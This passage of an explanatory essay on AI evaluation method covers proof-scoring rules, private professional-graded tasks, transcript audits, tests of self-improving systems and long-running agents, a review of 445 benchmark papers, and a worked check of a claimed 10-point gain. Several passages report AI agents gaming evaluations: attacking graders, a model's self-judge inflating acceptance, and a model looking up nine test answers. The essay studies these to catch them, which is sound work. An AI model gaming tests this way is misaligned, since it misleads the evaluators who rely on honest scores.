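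Correctness scores in the third batch ranged from −1 to 1, with 0 for a blank, to discourage bad proofs. If a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, a system with a chance p of being right would score p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average by submitting, so it should submit only if it is more than 50% confident. Siege left five problems blank and got three of the other five right. It solved 30% of all the problems and 60% of those it attempted, and readers need both figures.

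A cheaper grader weakens the test. *Continual Graph Memory* also reports evaluating its own system on the third batch by having a language model compare the results with the published answers. The paper notes that these grades are not reviews of the proofs. A system could state the right result even if its argument has a gap.

An unpublished problem can still resemble published work. One problem in the second batch was very similar to a published theorem about paper Möbius bands. Three systems solved it by adapting the published proof, and two of them reused the original author's labels without citing the paper. Adapting a proof takes skill, but not the same skill as finding a new argument. In other cases the systems found new arguments, including one that impressed the referees, for a problem on random processes.

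The organisers had also tried the second batch's problems on several models beforehand, and none of those models solved any of the final ten. As with Humanity's Last Exam, this kind of filter lowers the scores of similar models. Keeping a question private is also hard, because an evaluator has to send it to the company that runs the model. The organisers pre-tested only models available under an agreement that the company would retain no data, which excluded ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Each problem is secure for only one formal round, so experts have to spend time on new problems for every batch.

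The organisers chose problems to balance fields and difficulty levels, so the success rate doesn't describe mathematics as a whole. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) addresses this by testing models on randomly sampled conjectures, which prevents anyone from counting only the successes they have heard about.

### Private tasks graded by professionals

OpenAI's GDPval applies a similar idea to paid work. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs, with supporting files, and an experienced person produced a finished version of each. Other professionals compare that version with the AI's without knowing which is which. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and kept the rest private.

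The private tasks guard against leaks, and the professional graders can accept good work in a form that an answer key would reject. Polished presentation may still sway the graders, and their time is expensive. Other companies must also trust OpenAI, whose own models are in the comparison, not to train on the private tasks.

A win rate also leaves out how bad the losses are. Two models might each win 55% of their comparisons with a professional. If one loses the rest over clumsy wording and the other over serious legal mistakes, the equal scores are little help to someone choosing between them.

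### Reading transcripts and auditing the test

Keeping test questions private does little to stop an agent that attacks the grader. Evaluators can catch this by reading the full record of an attempt, including every command the agent ran, but they rarely have time to read every record. If a share q of passing attempts involved cheating, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen records of passing attempts is (1 − q)ⁿ. For 60 records, this chance is 5% when q is about 4.9%. Even if reviewers recognise every cheat they see, almost one pass in twenty could therefore be false when a sample of 60 shows no cheating.

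Once reviewers find cheating, they have to decide how to score it. Publishing the result under several scoring rules, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol, shows readers how much the result depends on that decision. First Proof goes further and publishes the logs, so that outsiders can apply their own rules.

Evaluators can audit the test itself to catch graders that accept bad work or reject good work. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* reports that the researchers Koyejo and Truong hope to work with benchmark organisations to correct or remove flawed benchmarks. AI makes such audits much cheaper, and OpenAI used it to find broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. However, AI auditors also make mistakes.

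In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had an AI assistant record what evidence each research paper in their study reported. A person then did the same for a random sample of 30 papers without seeing the assistant's answers. The assistant and the person disagreed on 177 of 900 entries, and a third reader, who didn't know which answers came from whom, sided with the person on 174 of them. Reading papers is a different task from checking code, but the result is a good reason to have people check at least a random sample of an AI audit.

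Evaluators should also decide in advance when they will retire a benchmark. Otherwise, a developer can create a gain by choosing which benchmarks to drop. Suppose a new model scores 2 points higher than its predecessor on eight benchmarks and 8 points lower on two. The average change is zero, but it becomes a 2-point gain if the developer retires the two benchmarks on which the model scored lower.

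Evaluators might set a rule to retire a test once the five best models have been statistically tied for six months, or once an audit finds faults in more than 5% of its tasks. They would then run the old and new tests on the same models so that readers can relate the two series of scores. Running both tests costs money, and any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. A test may also remain useful for small models after it stops being useful for the best ones.

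### Systems that improve themselves

Self-improving systems need a different kind of test. Like the evolved agents described earlier, they keep proposed changes that seem to help, but some systems also change their own training. A high final score shows that the finished system is good, but not that the process would work again or that the system has become better at improving itself.

Chen and colleagues examined how often researchers test those further claims. They searched for papers on "recursive self-improvement" posted up to 17 October 2026 and found 114 in which researchers ran such a process and reported the result. Of these, 90 described their own system as recursively self-improving. In 66 of the 90 (73%), the researchers ran the process only once or didn't state how many times they ran it.

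| Evidence reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| Final system tested on tasks that played no part in choosing changes | 54 of 90 |
| Comparison with another method given the same budget | 33 of 90 |
| Results checked for two or more runs of the whole process | 20 of 90 |
| Earlier and later improvement procedures compared from the same start, on the same budget | 4 of the 26 claiming a better procedure |

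A single run can look like steady progress when nothing has improved. Suppose a process tests an initial system and 25 proposed changes, all equally good, and keeps a change whenever it gets the highest score so far. Each of the first i scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the i-th score sets a record with probability 1/i. The expected number of accepted changes is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/26 ≈ 2.9.

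The log will therefore contain about three "improvements" that are pure luck. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but errors on shared tasks are correlated, which reduces the effect. Testing the final system on new tasks removes this bias, unless the new grader shares the old one's faults. In one study that Chen and colleagues cite, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their hidden accuracy stayed the same.

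Even a fair test of the final system can't show whether the improvement procedure got better, because the system it works on has changed as well. Suppose an early procedure and a later one would each add 10 points to system A and 80 to system B, because B is easier to improve. If researchers observe the early procedure on A and the later one on B, the later one will look far better, although the two are equally good.

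The remedy is a swap test, which applies the original and updated procedures to identical copies of a system with the same budget. In one of the four studies that did this, the original procedure added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2, which is direct evidence that the updated procedure is better. Several such comparisons are needed to tell whether the improvement would continue.

The 73% doesn't mean that 73% of the claimed gains are false. A study that claims only to have built a better system doesn't need a swap test, and some researchers may have repeated a run without reporting it. The AI assistant's errors also affect the counts for studies outside the sample that people checked. In that sample, a lower share, 41%, tested on tasks unused for selection, and 14% checked repeated runs, so the gap between testing the result and testing the process doesn't depend on the assistant.

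### Agents that work for days or weeks

For long-running agents, cost limits how precise a test can be. Suppose an evaluator can pay for 1,600 hours of expert work to set and calibrate tasks, enough for 1,600 one-hour tasks or ten 160-hour tasks. If an agent succeeds half the time, the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points with the short tasks and 31 with the long ones. Running the agent many times on the same ten tasks would reduce the error only partly, because the result would still depend on which ten tasks the evaluator chose.

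Long projects also tend to have unclear goals. Lee points out that in real workplaces, goals can change during a project and people may disagree about whether the result is good. If two reviewers both accept four of ten projects, both reject three and disagree about the other three, the success rate is 40% if a pass requires both reviewers and 70% if it requires only one. This range is in addition to the 31-point margin.

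Evaluators can avoid these disagreements by choosing tasks that a program can score, but then the tasks are less like real work. This is a large part of Witkin's criticism in *Against the METR graph*. METR's tasks rarely punish mistakes and don't involve other agents, and Witkin argues that its time horizon is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace many office workers. METR acknowledges these differences from real work. The differences limit what the trend implies about jobs, but they don't show that the measured improvement on its tasks is false.

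How an agent stores its notes can affect its score as much as the choice of model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar interactive environments with a standard program that let it carry forward notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% with a program that preserved its internal reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. An evaluator who changes both the model and this program between tests can't tell which produced a gain.

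### What 445 benchmark papers reported

Better security does not fix a test that measures the wrong thing. An Oxford-led review by Bean and colleagues, published in November 2025, examined how often benchmark developers address this problem. The team started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences and used keywords, a language model and then human reviewers to select 445 that introduced a benchmark. Twenty-nine experts recorded how each benchmark defined, sampled and scored the ability it was meant to measure.

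About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". At least 27% used some questions chosen because they were easy to obtain. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to. To compare models, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

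Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations for test developers. Developers should define precisely the ability they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, and choose questions that represent the whole task. If they reuse old data, they should explain its limitations. They should also hold back some questions in case others leak, compare models statistically, study the errors models make, and justify the claim that the test measures the intended ability.

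The percentages are approximate because reviewers of the same papers agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. A developer can follow all eight recommendations and still produce a test that saturates within a year, but its scores will be much easier to interpret until then.

### Rankings, absolute scores and field trials

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should lock a test set away. They instead put theirs on the internet and competed over them for years, yet the field made enormous progress. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt attributes this to benchmarks ranking models well, even though their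 absolute scores don't carry over to other data. The ranking stayed the same when researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on a deliberately different collection of pictures.

Hardt thinks that language models weaken this defence, because a worse model can rank higher if its training included more material like the test. Hardt suggests training every model on the same task-specific data before testing, so that all are equally prepared. Outsiders can't easily do this with closed models, and it measures how well a model can perform after this extra training, which may differ from how well it performs for users.

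When a leaderboard combines many tests, adding weak models can also change which model wins. Suppose a leaderboard adds up each model's rank on three tests, and the lowest total wins. Model A beats B on two tests and B beats A on the third, so A wins with a total of 4 to B's 5. Now add two weak models that finish below both A and B on the first two tests but between B and A on the third. A's rank on the third test drops from second to fourth, which raises its total to 6, and B wins with 5, although neither A nor B has changed.

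Other critics object to what people infer from the scores. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2022) argues that no test can measure general ability, because any test is finite and specific. It compares general benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that supposedly contains everything in the world. The paper accepts that benchmarks are useful for narrower purposes.

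Some critics would replace benchmarks with field trials, in which people do their normal work with and without an AI system. A trial can measure an absolute effect, such as hours saved, which Hardt says benchmark scores do not provide. It also includes the work of reviewing and correcting the system's output, which most tests leave out.

Field trials are slow and need many participants. If the time per job has a standard deviation of 60% of the average, detecting a 10% saving with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 565 jobs in each group. The model's developer may replace it before the trial ends, and the result may not apply to other companies. People can also game workplace measures. For example, programmers can split one change into two to meet a target.

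Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* argues that critics and defenders of benchmarks are both right because they want different things from a score. A researcher with twenty candidate models needs a quick ranking, which a benchmark can provide. A hospital about to rely on a system needs to know how often it will fail there, and only a trial under similar conditions can show that. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* includes the more optimistic view that benchmarks may answer a shrinking share of the questions people have about AI but provide more information than before because models can do so much more.

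### Checking a claimed 10-point gain

Suppose a company announces that its new model is 10 points better at reviewing contracts. All the numbers here are invented. The test has 500 public questions about single clauses, so before checking any scores, evaluators should narrow the claim to answering questions about clauses. They then make five checks that they chose in advance:

| Check | Finding | Old model | New model | Gain |
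|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's figures | | 64% | 74% | 10 |
| Same conditions? | The old model had a worse prompt, so they rerun it | 67% | 74% | 7 |
| Selected for its score? | The new model was the best of eight versions, so they retest it | 67% | 73% | 6 |
| Is the grader right? | Lawyers find and remove 40 faulty questions | 70% | 77% | 7 |
| Any cheating? | The new model looked up nine answers, which now count as wrong | 70% | 75% | 5 |
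| Does it hold on fresh questions? | Lawyers write 600 private ones | 66% | 71% | 5 |

Auditing the grader increased the measured gain, because the faulty questions had hidden some of the improvement. The new model cheated on nine questions by looking up the answers, and the old model had answered five of those correctly. The gain is 6.2 points if all nine are removed for both models and 7 points if the new model's answers to them are counted as correct.

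To calculate the uncertainty in the gain on the fresh questions, the evaluators count the questions that only one model got right. The new model alone was right on 78 and the old one alone on 48, so the gain is 30 / 600, or 5 percentage points. Its standard error is √(78 + 48 − 30² / 600) / 600, or 1.9 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 8.6 points. The improvement is probably real, and leaked answers seem to explain little of the gain that remained after the first four checks.

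The size of the improvement is harder to interpret. As *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* points out, most benchmark scores have no natural unit. Going from 66% to 71% removes about 15% of the errors, but a law firm can't convert that into hours saved. The fresh questions also have the same format as the public ones, so part of the new model's gain may still come from the format.

The evaluators therefore give both models 80 complete contracts and ask lawyers to grade the reviews without knowing which model wrote them. The lawyers accept 28 of the old model's reviews and 34 of the new one's, a gain of 7.5 percentage points. With so few contracts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −8 to 23 points. The evaluators would need about 1,500 contracts for each model to reliably detect a 5-point difference in acceptance.
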